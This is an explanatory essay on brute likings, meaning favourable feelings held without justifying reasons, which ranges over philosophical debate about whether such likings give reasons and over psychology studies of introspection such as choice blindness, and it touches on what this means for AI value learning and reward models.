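# Learning brute human likings that people cannot justify or articulate

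## What is a brute liking?

A person has a brute liking for something when they feel favourably towards it without basing that feeling on reasons. Joan, for example, loves the smell of rain on dry ground, and opens the window to smell it when a summer storm breaks. She can't say what is good about the smell, and she doesn't believe that it is healthy or that people who are indifferent to it have missed something they should have noticed. People have many likings of this sort, for flavours, faces, tunes, fabrics and streets. They also have brute dislikings, which are unfavourable feelings of the same kind.

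Joan also thinks that prisons should be reformed, and she can explain why at length. She believes that crowded prisons make people more likely to reoffend, and that the state would prevent more crime by spending the money elsewhere. If someone showed her that her figures on reoffending were wrong, she would accept that she had to reconsider, whereas no figures would give her a reason to reconsider her liking for the rain. Her opinion about prisons is a reasons-responsive value, which is an attitude that a person holds for reasons and would revise if those reasons turned out to be bad.

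In one sense, there surely is a reason why Joan likes the smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons. A justifying reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is whatever the person takes to count in favour. An explanatory reason accounts for what the person did, whether or not it counts in favour of doing it. In the encyclopedia's example, nothing justifies Othello's killing Desdemona, her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief that she was unfaithful explains what he does. The entry is about actions, but the same distinction applies to likings. A chemist can tell Joan that she is smelling oils that gather in the soil during dry weather and geosmin, a compound from soil bacteria that the human nose detects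 at several parts per trillion. A psychologist might add that she grew up on a farm where rain meant relief. All this may help to explain her liking, but none of it counts in favour of the smell.

Whether a liking is brute depends on the reasons the person *has*, which may not include every reason there is. A child who likes spinach for its taste and has never heard of vitamins has a brute liking for it, even though its health benefits are a good reason to eat it.

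Joan will also run out of reasons for her opinion about prisons if someone keeps asking for them. Hume gives an example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his enquiry into morals. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Hume thought that reasons can't go back forever, so something must be desirable on its own account. Joan's reasons end somewhere similar, perhaps in a hatred of suffering. Hume concluded that all ultimate ends, including moral ones, rest on sentiment, and many philosophers disagree. Whether or not he was right, several beliefs connect Joan's opinion about prisons to the end it rests on, and any of them could be false. Her liking for the smell of rain doesn't depend on any such beliefs.

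### Three properties that come apart

A liking is brute if it lacks any justification. It may also be hard to put into words, or persist whatever reasons anyone brings against it, but these are separate properties and neither makes a liking brute.

Suppose a man likes bitter things. He drinks his coffee black, orders tonic without gin and eats grapefruit pith. He knows exactly what he likes, and the word "bitter" is enough for a friend to order for him at a restaurant neither has visited. But he can't justify liking bitter things. *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (Sobel 2019) opens with likings of the same sort: one person loves Lagavulin, a whisky, another prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton, and another prefers sitting in an eggshell blue room to a canary yellow one.

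A liking is inarticulate when the person cannot describe its object or cause well enough for someone else to predict it. A man who falls for certain faces, and could not tell a matchmaker which ones, has an inarticulate liking. Joan can't give a reason for liking the smell of rain, but "rain on dry ground" describes it well enough for anyone to predict when she will open the window. A liking can also be partly inarticulate. Joan's phrase doesn't settle whether she would enjoy mitti attar, a perfume that imitates the smell of wet earth, and she might have to open the bottle to find out.

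Being unable to state reasons does not show that someone lacks them, either. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, compares two students who both believe, correctly, that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers that includes him. The other has read the plays with the help of a good teacher and has slowly come to see how good they are. The second student has better grounds for his belief, but he may be unable to say what they are. Even the teacher can state only some of what makes the plays great. Ebels-Duggan also claims that no report could capture all of it, because if one could, the teacher would be able to give it and the difference between the two students would disappear. That step is open to doubt, because a list might state every merit of *King Lear* and still not lead a student to appreciate the play. Her more modest claim still holds, that a person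 can have good reasons for an attitude and be unable to state them. Editors, referees and prize juries are probably in this position much of the time, and Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, have tried to measure how much of such verdicts on texts written criteria fail to capture.

The student who has read the plays and the man who falls for certain faces may both say "I don't know, I just do" when asked why. Only the student's attitude rests on reasons, but an observer cannot tell this from their answers.

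Suppose a man loves the town where he grew up. He can easily describe what he loves: the canal, the smell of the brewery, the way people shorten each other's names. He doesn't think the town is better than others, and would admit that it is worse than most. When his daughter points out the damp, the poor schools and the long drive to a hospital, he agrees with every word and stays as fond of the place as before. His attachment is unjustified, easy to describe and lasting. But a liking that argument doesn't change may still be short-lived. People go off a song after hearing it fifty times in a week, with no reason involved. Beliefs can also resist argument. Someone who came to a view on prisons through good evidence may cling to it after that evidence is discredited.

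Ebels-Duggan might well refuse to call the man's attachment to his home town brute. She argues against philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, who take love to be a plain attraction that comes over a person. She objects that, on their view, asking why someone loves would be like asking why they have a headache, which is a question only about causes. She thinks love of a person includes a conviction that the person is valuable, and she treats love of the Grand Canyon or Lake Michigan in much the same way. The same might apply to a home town, but whether the man's attachment is brute depends largely on how he sees it. If he thinks that anyone who spent enough time there would find something worth loving, he is claiming to have seen a value, and his attitude may have grounds that he can't fully state. If he says only that it's home, his attachment does seem brute.

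She even wonders, in a footnote, whether a love of coffee ice cream is wholly brute, since it seems to make sense to ask the person why they love it. The question does make sense, but the usual answers ("it's not too sweet") name the feature that the person likes. If asked what is so good about that feature, the person has no further answer, much like Hume's man when asked why he hates pain. Her doubt is still fair, because many likings are probably part brute and part based on reasons. Calling such a liking brute is a claim about whatever remains of it once the reasons are removed.

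### Liking, wanting and approving

Liking is a favourable response to a thing, such as finding a smell pleasant. Wanting is a pull towards getting or doing something. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys, and experiments have separated the two. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that people have no reasons to like or dislike sensations and simply like or dislike them.

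Judging something good is also different from liking it. The student with the memorised list judges Shakespeare great but may find every play dull, and many people love films they think are rubbish.

Moral approval, unlike liking, implies that people who feel otherwise are wrong. *Arguing The Nature Of Values* (2012), a New Hampshire Public Radio commentary prompted by a book of Thomas Nagel's, gives the example of one person who likes chocolate ice cream and another who prefers vanilla. Their tastes differ, but they don't disagree. But if Joan's neighbour approves of prisons as they are, the two of them do disagree. Moral approval also depends on facts in a way that Joan's enjoyment of the rain does not. Hume considered moral approval a feeling too, but he pointed out that nobody can tell whether a killer is guilty before learning whether the dead man was the aggressor.

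A matter of mere taste is a choice, such as between ice-cream flavours, where what a person has reason to choose depends on how that person responds to the options. In an earlier paper, *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), Sobel has in mind flavours, smells, the feel of things, colours and patterns, and simple sounds. Sobel's example is a preference for diet Coke over diet Pepsi, where it is hard to see what reason there could be apart from the preference. Sobel admits that the category's boundaries are vague. They also differ from those of brute liking, because "mere taste" applies to choices and "brute liking" to feelings. For example, a man's fondness for his home town may be brute, but whether to move his children back there is not a matter of mere taste.

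### Learning what people value

These distinctions matter in practice for value learning, which means inferring what people value from evidence such as statements, choices or comparisons, so that a system can act on it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a very demanding version, which is to infer a utility function from human behaviour and have an AI system maximize it. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that people value more. Writing one by hand is unlikely to work, because even small errors can lead to bad results, so the hope is that data will narrow it down. The aim is to do more than imitate people, since a system that only copied them could do no better than they do.

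To do better than people, however, a system needs some account of which human actions are mistakes, a difficulty that comes up in the discussion beneath the essay. Brute likings make this harder. If Joan backs a prison policy that leads to more crime, we can examine her reasons to find where she went wrong. If she lets her dinner go cold at the window, there are no reasons we can check to tell whether that is a slip or something she cares about.

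The evidence comes in two main forms. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, with or without reasons. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. Joan states a preference when she says "I love that smell." If she opens the window, an observer might infer a preference for the smell, but the evidence is weak because she might only want cool air.

Either kind may be based on an error, so many philosophers turn to idealization, which replaces a person's actual attitudes with those they would have after improvements such as fuller information or reflection. Sobel describes someone who strongly desires pineapple but is badly wrong about how it tastes. Sobel argues that, in an important sense, this desire isn't for pineapple. Information can correct the desire without justifying a liking for the fruit.

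Developers of language models usually work with narrower tools than a utility function for everything people care about. One is a reward model, which they train on human judgments to score outputs. They use its scores to train another model or select among its outputs. Typically, people read two answers and pick the better one without having to explain why, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and a second model learns to write answers that score well. A rubric, by contrast, is a written list of criteria for scoring outputs, and a constitution is a longer statement of principles with a similar purpose. According to Spangher and colleagues, developers now improve models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and verifiers, which are programs that check an answer automatically.

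A rubric can include a liking that someone can't justify, as long as they can articulate it. A rubric for drinks could easily include "bitter", even though the man with the grapefruit can't justify liking it. But a rubric can't include what draws someone to certain faces, or what a student sees in Shakespeare, if they can't put it into words. Spangher and colleagues divide preference into four parts: what programs can check, what words can express, what judges share but written criteria miss, and a remainder that combines one person's private taste with random noise. Grouping private taste with noise is sensible in a study of shared standards, but the remainder may hold much of what someone needs to know to serve Joan in particular.

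Brute likings raise two questions. The first is whether a system can learn them from what people say, what they choose, and which of two things they pick. The second is how much weight they should get, once learned, beside values that people hold for reasons. Answering one does little to answer the other. A system might perfectly predict a man's taste for humiliating waiters, but that wouldn't mean the system should arrange more chances for him to do it. Joan's love of rain may deserve to count when a landlord decides whether to pave the yard under her window, yet it may go uncounted because the form asks tenants for reasons and she can't give any.

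## Does a liking give a reason if nothing justifies it?

When a stranger says he likes coffee ice cream better than vanilla, nobody asks him to defend this, and nearly everyone would agree that he has more reason, in the justifying sense, to order the coffee. A landlord who ignores Joan's love of rain because she can't give reasons for it is assuming instead that a liking counts only if something justifies it. Most philosophers agree that the stranger has more reason to order the coffee, but they disagree about where that reason comes from, and so about which other unreasoned attitudes should be treated the same way.

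On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons come from what they want or care about, or would care about if they thought clearly. On a value-based theory, reasons come from the worth of what the person would do or get, never from the fact that they want it. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A value-based theorist thinks a passer-by has a reason to save the child even if he doesn't care about the child and nothing could make him care.

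Brute likings seem to be a problem for both theories. The stranger's reason to order coffee seems to come from his preference, which counts against value-based theories. But value-based theorists can reply with Hume's point that reasons come to an end. A desire-based theorist has to say that the stranger has no reason for wanting whatever he wants for its own sake. It is hard to see how an attitude held for no reason could give anyone a reason to act, and Derek Parfit complained that desire-based theories were "built on sand".

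### Parfit on liking and wanting

Parfit believed that desires never give reasons, but he treated likings differently. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, quotes a draft of Parfit's book *On What Matters* that discusses "hedonic" likings and dislikings, which are people's responses to sensations they are having now. Some people like cold showers and others hate them, and Parfit disliked the touch of velvet. He thought that nobody makes a mistake in such cases, since "we are not responding or failing to respond to any reasons". But in his view, the conscious state of having a sensation and liking it is good, and people have reasons to seek good states. Similarly, pain is bad because the state of having a sensation and disliking it is bad.

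Parfit holds that a liking can give a reason even if nothing justifies it. When the storm breaks and Joan enjoys the smell, she isn't responding to any reason, but her enjoyment is good and gives her a reason to stay at the window.

She may also *want* to be enjoying the smell. Parfit calls such a desire "meta-hedonic" and claims that it differs from a liking in four ways. First, someone who wants not to be hearing a squeak of chalk that they dislike gets what they want if the squeaking stops or if they stop minding it, but nothing would count as fulfilling the dislike itself. Second, desires can concern the future, whereas nobody can now dislike tomorrow's squeak. Third, likings make conscious states good or bad and so create reasons, which Parfit thinks desires can't do. Fourth, people can have reasons for their meta-hedonic desires, such as the desire not to be in agony, but not for their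 likings.

Parfit needed this distinction for an argument about agony. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony next year, even someone who doesn't care what happens to them next year. Parfit thought that desire-based theories couldn't allow for this, because such a person has no present desire that could provide the reason. If likings were desires, however, his opponents could at least appeal to the person's future dislike of the agony.

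Sobel agrees that likings give reasons but doubts that Parfit has shown they aren't desires. To say that likings create reasons and desires don't is to assume what is in dispute. The other differences show at most that liking isn't a *meta-hedonic* desire. It might still be another kind of desire, aimed at a sensation the person is having. Liking one thing more than another also seems to go along with a preference between the experiences. To find out whether the stranger likes coffee more than vanilla, we would have him taste both and ask which experience he prefers for the way it feels.

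The philosopher Roger Crisp offered a counterexample in which someone who has never felt serious pain wants to feel it briefly, for the novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new and not because of how it feels. That seems right, and it leaves very little difference between liking a sensation and preferring it. Sobel had already responded to Parfit's complaint about sand in an earlier paper. If our likings give us reasons, and we have no reasons for our likings, then some reasons do rest on sand and are still supported well enough.

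### Taste and enjoyment

T. M. Scanlon has a simpler explanation of the stranger's order. The stranger has more reason to choose coffee because he will enjoy it more. Scanlon doesn't think that the desire for coffee adds to this reason. To desire something, in his sense, is to have one's attention drawn again and again to features that look like reasons for it. A man may keep noticing the merits of a new computer while knowing that his old one does everything he needs. Scanlon thinks that this desire gives him no reason to buy the new one.

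Sobel asks what enjoyment is and argues that either answer causes trouble. If it is a sensation, like pins and needles, that people have when they eat ice cream or lie in the sun, then someone could have the sensation and not care for it. That would surprise us, as would someone who liked the taste of dirt, but it is hard to say what mistake this person would be making. Telling them to seek the sensation anyway would be like telling the stranger that vanilla is the better flavour. There may also be no such sensation. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, looked for a quality that all pleasures share and found only a relation to desire.

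Alternatively, people might enjoy an experience only if they favour it while having it. This is more plausible, but then whether they have a reason depends on whether they favour the experience, and favouring looks very much like desire. Scanlon wanted to explain matters of taste without relying on desire, but this account makes desire the ground of the reason.

Scanlon accepted that people desire a pleasant experience while they are having it, but he replied that the desire affects the experience, and that the reason comes from the sensation and desire together. Sobel then asks us to imagine that liking the taste of coffee changes how it tastes. If someone has to like this altered taste to have a reason to seek it, then two people could experience exactly the same taste and only the one who liked it would have a reason, so the taste can't be what gives the reason. If he doesn't have to like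 it, he might have a reason to seek a taste that he dislikes. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that the feel of an experience alone gives the reason. It is less effective against Scanlon's view, because a person who dislikes the altered taste isn't in the same overall state as a person who likes it.

In *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, Tanyi (2011) defends the view that pleasure is the feeling of liking something, rather than an ordinary sensation like pins and needles. The feeling varies with what the person likes, much as coloured things have no single shade in common. On this view, a person can fail to want a particular pleasure without making a mistake, but it would be a mistake not to want to feel good at all. Tanyi cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that traces liking and wanting to different brain systems, though he accepts that such findings don't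 settle the philosophical question. He also admits that liking may count as a desire in some broad sense. If so, it rests on no reasons, but he thinks the reason it gives comes from how it feels and not from its being fulfilled.

Heathwood concedes more than Tanyi does, because he thinks that pleasure depends on desire. His reason is that the same sensation can please one person and not another. Some people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, while others don't mind it, and a perfume can begin to nauseate someone although its smell hasn't changed. On his view, enjoying an experience means having it while wanting to be having it. But he denies that this makes the stranger's reason desire-based.

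One of his arguments is about time. The desire that makes the ice cream enjoyable is the one the stranger will have while eating it. But the usual arguments for desire-based theories link a person's reasons to what they want now, or could come to want by thinking clearly. Many defenders of these theories say, for instance, that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. Parfit imagined a smoker who doesn't care about her later life and wouldn't care however carefully she thought about it. The desires she will have when she is ill can't move her today. If they still give her a reason to stop smoking, that reason is the kind value-based theorists believe in.

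Heathwood also argues that desire is only one part of enjoyment. Suppose knowledge is worth having. Truth is part of knowledge, since nobody can know something false, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make just any statement true. Likewise, tasting something while wanting to taste it could be good, and give a reason, even if neither the taste nor the wanting gives one alone.

The argument about time is the weaker of the two. Heathwood admits that it doesn't affect desire-based theorists who rely on other arguments, and Sobel sees no reason why they should have to ignore future desires. The argument about parts is harder to answer. A critic can point out that if two customers had the same taste in their mouths, only the wanting would distinguish the one with a reason to go on eating. But truth also distinguishes knowledge from a false belief, and we don't say that truth alone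 makes knowledge worth having. The two sides agree about every order at the counter, and that the stranger doesn't have to justify his taste. They still disagree about whether to call the desire the source of his reason or a part of the source.

Heathwood applies the same reasoning to well-being. Many philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Richard Brandt, who defended such a theory, imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, it won't do him any good. Heathwood concludes that people benefit from getting a thing only if they still want it when they get it. On this view, a brute liking can matter to someone's well-being as much as any other liking, but only while it lasts.

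### Feeling like it

So far the reason has come from enjoyment, but Chang argues in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* that merely feeling like doing something can give a reason to do it. Joseph Raz disagrees. He divides desires into those that depend on believing their object is worth having and urges that come over people and give them no reasons. Chang thinks this leaves out many ordinary desires. She sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel while walking down the pavement, and in a restaurant she may feel drawn to green food and order the spinach. She doesn't believe she has a reason to want these things, but she isn't compelled to want them either. The cartwheel simply appeals to her, and it makes sense to ask her why, even if she has no answer.

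To show that such desires can give reasons, Chang uses the old story of a donkey standing between two identical bales of hay. Suppose the donkey feels like eating the left one, but not because of the bale's position or any other feature. We would be puzzled if it went to the right one instead, and Chang thinks this is because it would be going against its only reason for choosing one bale over the other. Since the bales are identical, the donkey could enjoy the left one more only because it feels like eating that one, which answers the objection that the extra enjoyment is the real reason.

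Chang thinks that what a person feels like can settle a choice between less similar options too. One way home might be long and scenic and the other short and lined with shops, with equally good reasons for each. She also doesn't think the reasons have to balance. If someone feels like Chinese food, that counts in favour of having it, even if the Italian restaurant is better on every other ground. But feeling like something doesn't count in every choice. Someone who can save either one drowning stranger or two shouldn't consider what they feel like doing.

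Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, accepts that the donkey's choice would be puzzling but offers another explanation. Imagine a woman who believes that it is Tuesday and that the bins go out on Tuesdays, but fails to conclude that the bins go out today. She puzzles us because something seems to have gone wrong in her thinking. Yet the fact that it is Tuesday supports the conclusion, not her belief that it is. Similarly, if a donkey ignores its own attraction, its mind may be working badly, but it need not be ignoring a reason. Shaw also reports a less sceptical response by Tanyi, who thinks that people facing a tie have some further reason, such as efficiency or spontaneity, to follow their desires.

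Shaw's explanation undermines the argument from ties, but it does little to explain the dinner example. What a person feels like eating seems obviously relevant there, whether or not ignoring it would be odd. The value-based theorist can still say that it's relevant because people usually enjoy what they feel like eating, which would return the argument to where it was with Scanlon.

In *Reason and Desire*, Tanyi tries to fit Chang's cartwheel example into the theory that people only want things that seem to them to have reasons in their favour. Of the three ways he considers, one is to say that people who act on such whims don't act intentionally, but he sees no good ground for treating the whims as mere urges. Another is to say that people respond to reasons without thinking of them. Tanyi finds this too vague, because a kleptomaniac also responds to her beliefs about the world, such as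 that a jewel is shiny and easy to steal, and we don't want to call her urge a response to reasons.

The third way, which Tanyi accepts, comes from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. Infants look surprised when a solid object behaves in a way solid objects don't, although they have no concept of a physical object. Hawkins suggests that attraction is similar, in that some of people's responses feel fitting before they have a concept of a reason. She calls this kind of feeling an "evaluative impression" and suggests that people still have it as adults. So the cartwheel feels like something that makes sense to do, even though Chang doesn't judge that it does.

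Hawkins and Tanyi both say that this hypothesis has no experimental support so far. It may well explain why a whim doesn't feel like a twitch. But even if it is correct, it doesn't justify Chang's liking, since she can't point to anything that makes the cartwheel fitting. Her liking would feel as if she had a reason for it but would still be brute.

### The man who turns on radios

Some unreasoned dispositions seem to give no reason to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this state gave him not even a weak reason to turn on radios, because it didn't include the thought that doing so would lead to something good or avoid something bad.

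Quinn's explanation would cast doubt on whether many brute likings give reasons, since people often like things without having any such thought. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree that the man has no reason, but they say this is because he feels no attraction to turning on radios.

Smithies and Weiss support this with the principle that a person has a reason only if, on reflection, it would be rational for them to believe they have it. If the man with the radios reflected, he would notice that he doesn't enjoy what he is doing, doesn't feel like doing it and isn't helping anyone. The only sensible conclusion would be that he has no reason to do it. If he felt attracted to turning on radios, he could notice that feeling, and it would seem to him to count in favour of doing it. They mean what is rational given what the person knows, which may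 not be what a better-informed friend would advise.

A feeling can give someone a reason even when they aren't having it at the time. Someone who can't stand tomatoes has a reason to skip them at the salad bar even while deep in conversation, because they would feel disgust if they thought about eating one. A compulsion alone doesn't give a reason, since an urge to vomit can be irresistible without making vomiting seem attractive. But the feeling needn't come with any belief that its object is good. Smithies and Weiss even hold that a man with a sudden desire to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, although he has a much stronger reason not to make himself sick.

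If they are right, Joan's love of the rain gives her a reason and the man's disposition to turn on radios doesn't. Shaw doubts that the feeling can explain this difference. If it could, it shouldn't matter how the feeling arose. But a device in someone's brain might make them feel drawn to acquiring saucers of mud, or racial hatred might make a professor feel an aversion to students with a certain skin colour. Shaw thinks that such feelings do nothing to make acting on them rational. Pain, by contrast, gives someone a reason to take painkillers whatever its cause, even if it comes from a disorder of the nervous system.

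Shaw suggests that the function of attraction is what matters. In an account Shaw takes from Peter Railton, seeing someone drink a cold beer can make a person want one and expect to enjoy it. If the beer disappoints, they will be less inclined to want another. A system that corrects itself in this way tends to steer people towards things that are good for them. Shaw thinks this may be why acting on our attractions is usually rational, and why the device and the hatred undermine them.

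Smithies and Weiss could reply that the attraction to mud, like the yen for paint, gives a weak reason that almost anything would outweigh. That reply is harder to accept in the professor's case, where most people will think the aversion should count for nothing. But those people may be judging the aversion morally rather than judging what is rational given the professor's state of mind.

Shaw's examples are also more about wanting than about liking. The person with the device wants the mud before having any. If they then put their fingers in it and loved the feeling, their enjoyment would be much more like the pain, and its strange cause would hardly matter. Most brute likings have accidental causes too, and these should matter just as little. If Joan's love of the rain goes back to her childhood on a farm, her enjoyment is no less worth having.

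### Must a brute liking be trivial?

A brute liking can be important to the person who has it, although the examples in this debate, many of which involve ice cream, make such likings seem trivial. Raz and Scanlon both allow that desires might occasionally give reasons, but Scanlon calls these "special, rather trivial cases", such as taking one route to the office because he feels like it.

Scanlon himself says that his reasons to help his friends depend on his affection for them, and that "this dependence on my feelings does not render those reasons trivial". Chang says something similar about careers, partners and places to live. For example, a woman's other reasons might favor becoming a doctor, but she might be so drawn to philosophy that, all things considered, she ought to be a philosopher.

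Harry Frankfurt went furthest, arguing in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that love need not be a response to the worth of what a person loves. In his view, a father's children are precious to him because he loves them, not because he has compared them with other children and found them better. His love then gives him reasons to look after them. If Frankfurt was right, some of people's most serious reasons come from a love they cannot give reasons for.

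Niko Kolodny had already argued against earlier versions of this view in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003). He thinks people's reason for loving someone is their relationship with that person. A father has a reason to love his daughter because she is his daughter, and a woman has a reason to love an old friend because of their friendship. This makes better sense of the thought that a parent who feels nothing for a child is failing to respond to something. If nothing counts in favour of love, it's not clear what the parent is getting wrong.

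Kolodny's view works well for families and old friends, but it can't explain how most friendships begin. When two people meet at a bus stop and take to each other, they have no relationship yet to value, and often neither could say what the attraction was. That brute liking may grow into a love that is no longer brute. Twenty years later, their friendship may give each of them a reason to sit up all night with the other in hospital, even if they aren't getting on that week.

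### Seeing different values

All these philosophers assume that when tastes differ, as with coffee and vanilla, the difference lies in the people, not in what they respond to. Thomas Nagel, who believed that many values are objective, wrote that "one would have to be dotty" to find the source of such personal values in the objects themselves. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, defends the view Nagel dismissed. She wants to show that value could be out in the world for people to discover, even though one person loves dancing, another hates it, and neither is wrong.

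Kirwin thinks that people differ in their ability to appreciate value, much as they differ in what they notice in a room. In Kirwin's example, several people walk into the same professor's study. The janitor sees a banana skin among the waste paper, a botanist sees that the plants on the windowsill are rare orchids, and a detective notices that somebody has cleaned the room suspiciously well. Their knowledge leads them to notice different things, all of which are really there. Similarly, someone who grew up with classical music, or has unusually sharp hearing, might hear what is good in a quartet, while someone else is more easily moved by the blues. People can still be mistaken. A student who saw small pink elephants among the plants wouldn't be showing special expertise, because there are no elephants there.

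In support of this, Kirwin describes coming to like Rothko's paintings. It seemed to her that they had always had a strange depth she hadn't been able to see before, not that she had merely begun to enjoy big red squares. A friend who knows someone well can sometimes bring on such a change of taste by choosing the right piece of Beethoven and pointing out the moments to listen for.

If Kirwin is right, many likings that seem brute are more like the student's love of Shakespeare in Ebels-Duggan's example, which rests on merits he has seen but can't describe. That is believable for Rothko and Beethoven, at least if aesthetic judgments can have reasons behind them, but harder to believe for ice cream. Someone who dislikes coffee can taste it well, and may be more sensitive to its bitterness than the stranger is, so it is unclear what they are failing to notice. Likings also fade without any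 apparent loss of expertise, as when someone goes off a song but hears it as well as before. Kirwin argues only that differences in taste don't rule out objective value, and she makes a good case, at least for the arts. She doesn't try to persuade people who reject objective value altogether.

### Coffee or vanilla

If the stranger will enjoy coffee ice cream more than vanilla, he has a reason to order it on all these views, and he doesn't have to defend his taste. Parfit and Scanlon would say that the enjoyment is good and gives him the reason. Heathwood would agree, and add that the enjoyment consists partly in his wanting the taste while he has it. Sobel would say that his preference gives him the reason, provided he knows what coffee ice cream tastes like. Kirwin could say that the flavour is worth enjoying, that he is good at appreciating it, and that the customer behind him may be just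 as good at appreciating vanilla.

The views differ when the stranger wants something he won't enjoy. Suppose he feels like coffee today, although he has tried it several times and never liked it. Scanlon, Heathwood and Parfit would find no reason in the craving itself, though Parfit would allow that the stranger might have a reason to order the coffee if the craving would otherwise distract him all afternoon. Chang would say that feeling like coffee gives him some reason to order it, and so would Smithies and Weiss, but they could all agree that the likely disappointment is a stronger reason not to. Shaw might wonder why the earlier disappointments hadn't weakened the craving, and whether it was still the kind of attraction that people can usually trust.

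Or suppose he doesn't feel like coffee but would love it once he had some, as people can enjoy exercise after a friend has dragged them to the gym. Parfit, Scanlon and Heathwood would say he has a reason to order it anyway. Chang can agree, because she thinks some reasons come from enjoyment and others from what people feel like doing. A friend who knew his tastes could buy him the coffee for that reason, even if neither of them could say what was good about it.

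## Do people know why they like what they like?

If a friend asked the stranger why he prefers coffee ice cream to vanilla, he would probably have an answer, perhaps that vanilla is too sweet. He would be explaining his taste rather than defending it, but his explanation could be false. He might happily eat desserts sweeter than vanilla, and he might have come to like coffee because his grandfather's kitchen smelled of it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can explain their own likings, and some have found that trying to explain a liking can change it.

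### Stockings, nightgowns and a cold teacher

The best-known test is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked whether position might have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look. Another 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people by changing how the garments smelled.

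The shoppers were judging quality, though, which isn't the same as liking. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies comes closer to testing liking. They showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was friendly and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrusted his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent hardly differed between the two, yet most students who saw the friendly version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact they disliked those traits because he was cold.

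Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people guess what causes their likings instead of observing it. They rely on everyday ideas about what makes people like things, much as an outsider would. These guesses are often right because the causes are often obvious. A man who says he liked a film because it was funny is probably correct, but on this view a friend who watched it with him could have guessed the same reason.

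Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. So their studies show that people can be confidently wrong about what influences them, but not how often this happens in daily life.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the shoppers were wrong about why they chose. They take up an older objection that position didn't directly cause the choices. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before, and preferred the new pair as long as it seemed no worse, they would end up with the rightmost of the four identical pairs. They would be choosing on quality, as they said, and would be right to deny that position mattered.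 Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and taking the last, which wouldn't mean that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's review asked why, in that case, the shoppers hadn't described this rule instead of insisting that their pair was better. The philosopher answers that the experiment's design practically encouraged them to make something up, because the stockings were identical and there was no good reason to choose one pair. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark, and people may do much better when they have acted for a reason. The philosopher makes the same complaint about experiments in which people can't justify their moral verdicts.

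This is a good defence of the view that people know their reasons, but it barely applies to brute likings. Someone with a brute liking has no reason to find, so if a friend presses him for one, he is in much the same position as the shoppers. He may still know which feature he likes, as the man who eats grapefruit pith does, but he is likely to be wrong about how he came to like it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without knowing why she chose it. Newell and Shanks also point to later research in which people's own accounts predicted their responses better than outsiders' guesses did. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977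 claims had gone too far. It seems safe to say that people sometimes misidentify the causes of their likings and feel sure of themselves when they do, but the stronger claim that they know no more about these causes than a bystander looks wrong.

### Swapped faces

The stocking study can show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper gave a false explanation, since some of them would have chosen the right-most pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify false explanations from individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both pictures face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each of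 the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with a hidden card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. The experimenters later told them about the trick and let them pick out any photographs that might have been swapped, but this brought the total to no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. People who could take as long as they wanted to choose did somewhat better but still missed most of the swaps. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick if someone had tried it on them. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

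The participants also explained choices they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations went with swapped photographs found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other participants seemed to remember the face they had really chosen, and said they liked a woman's smile while holding a picture of someone solemn.

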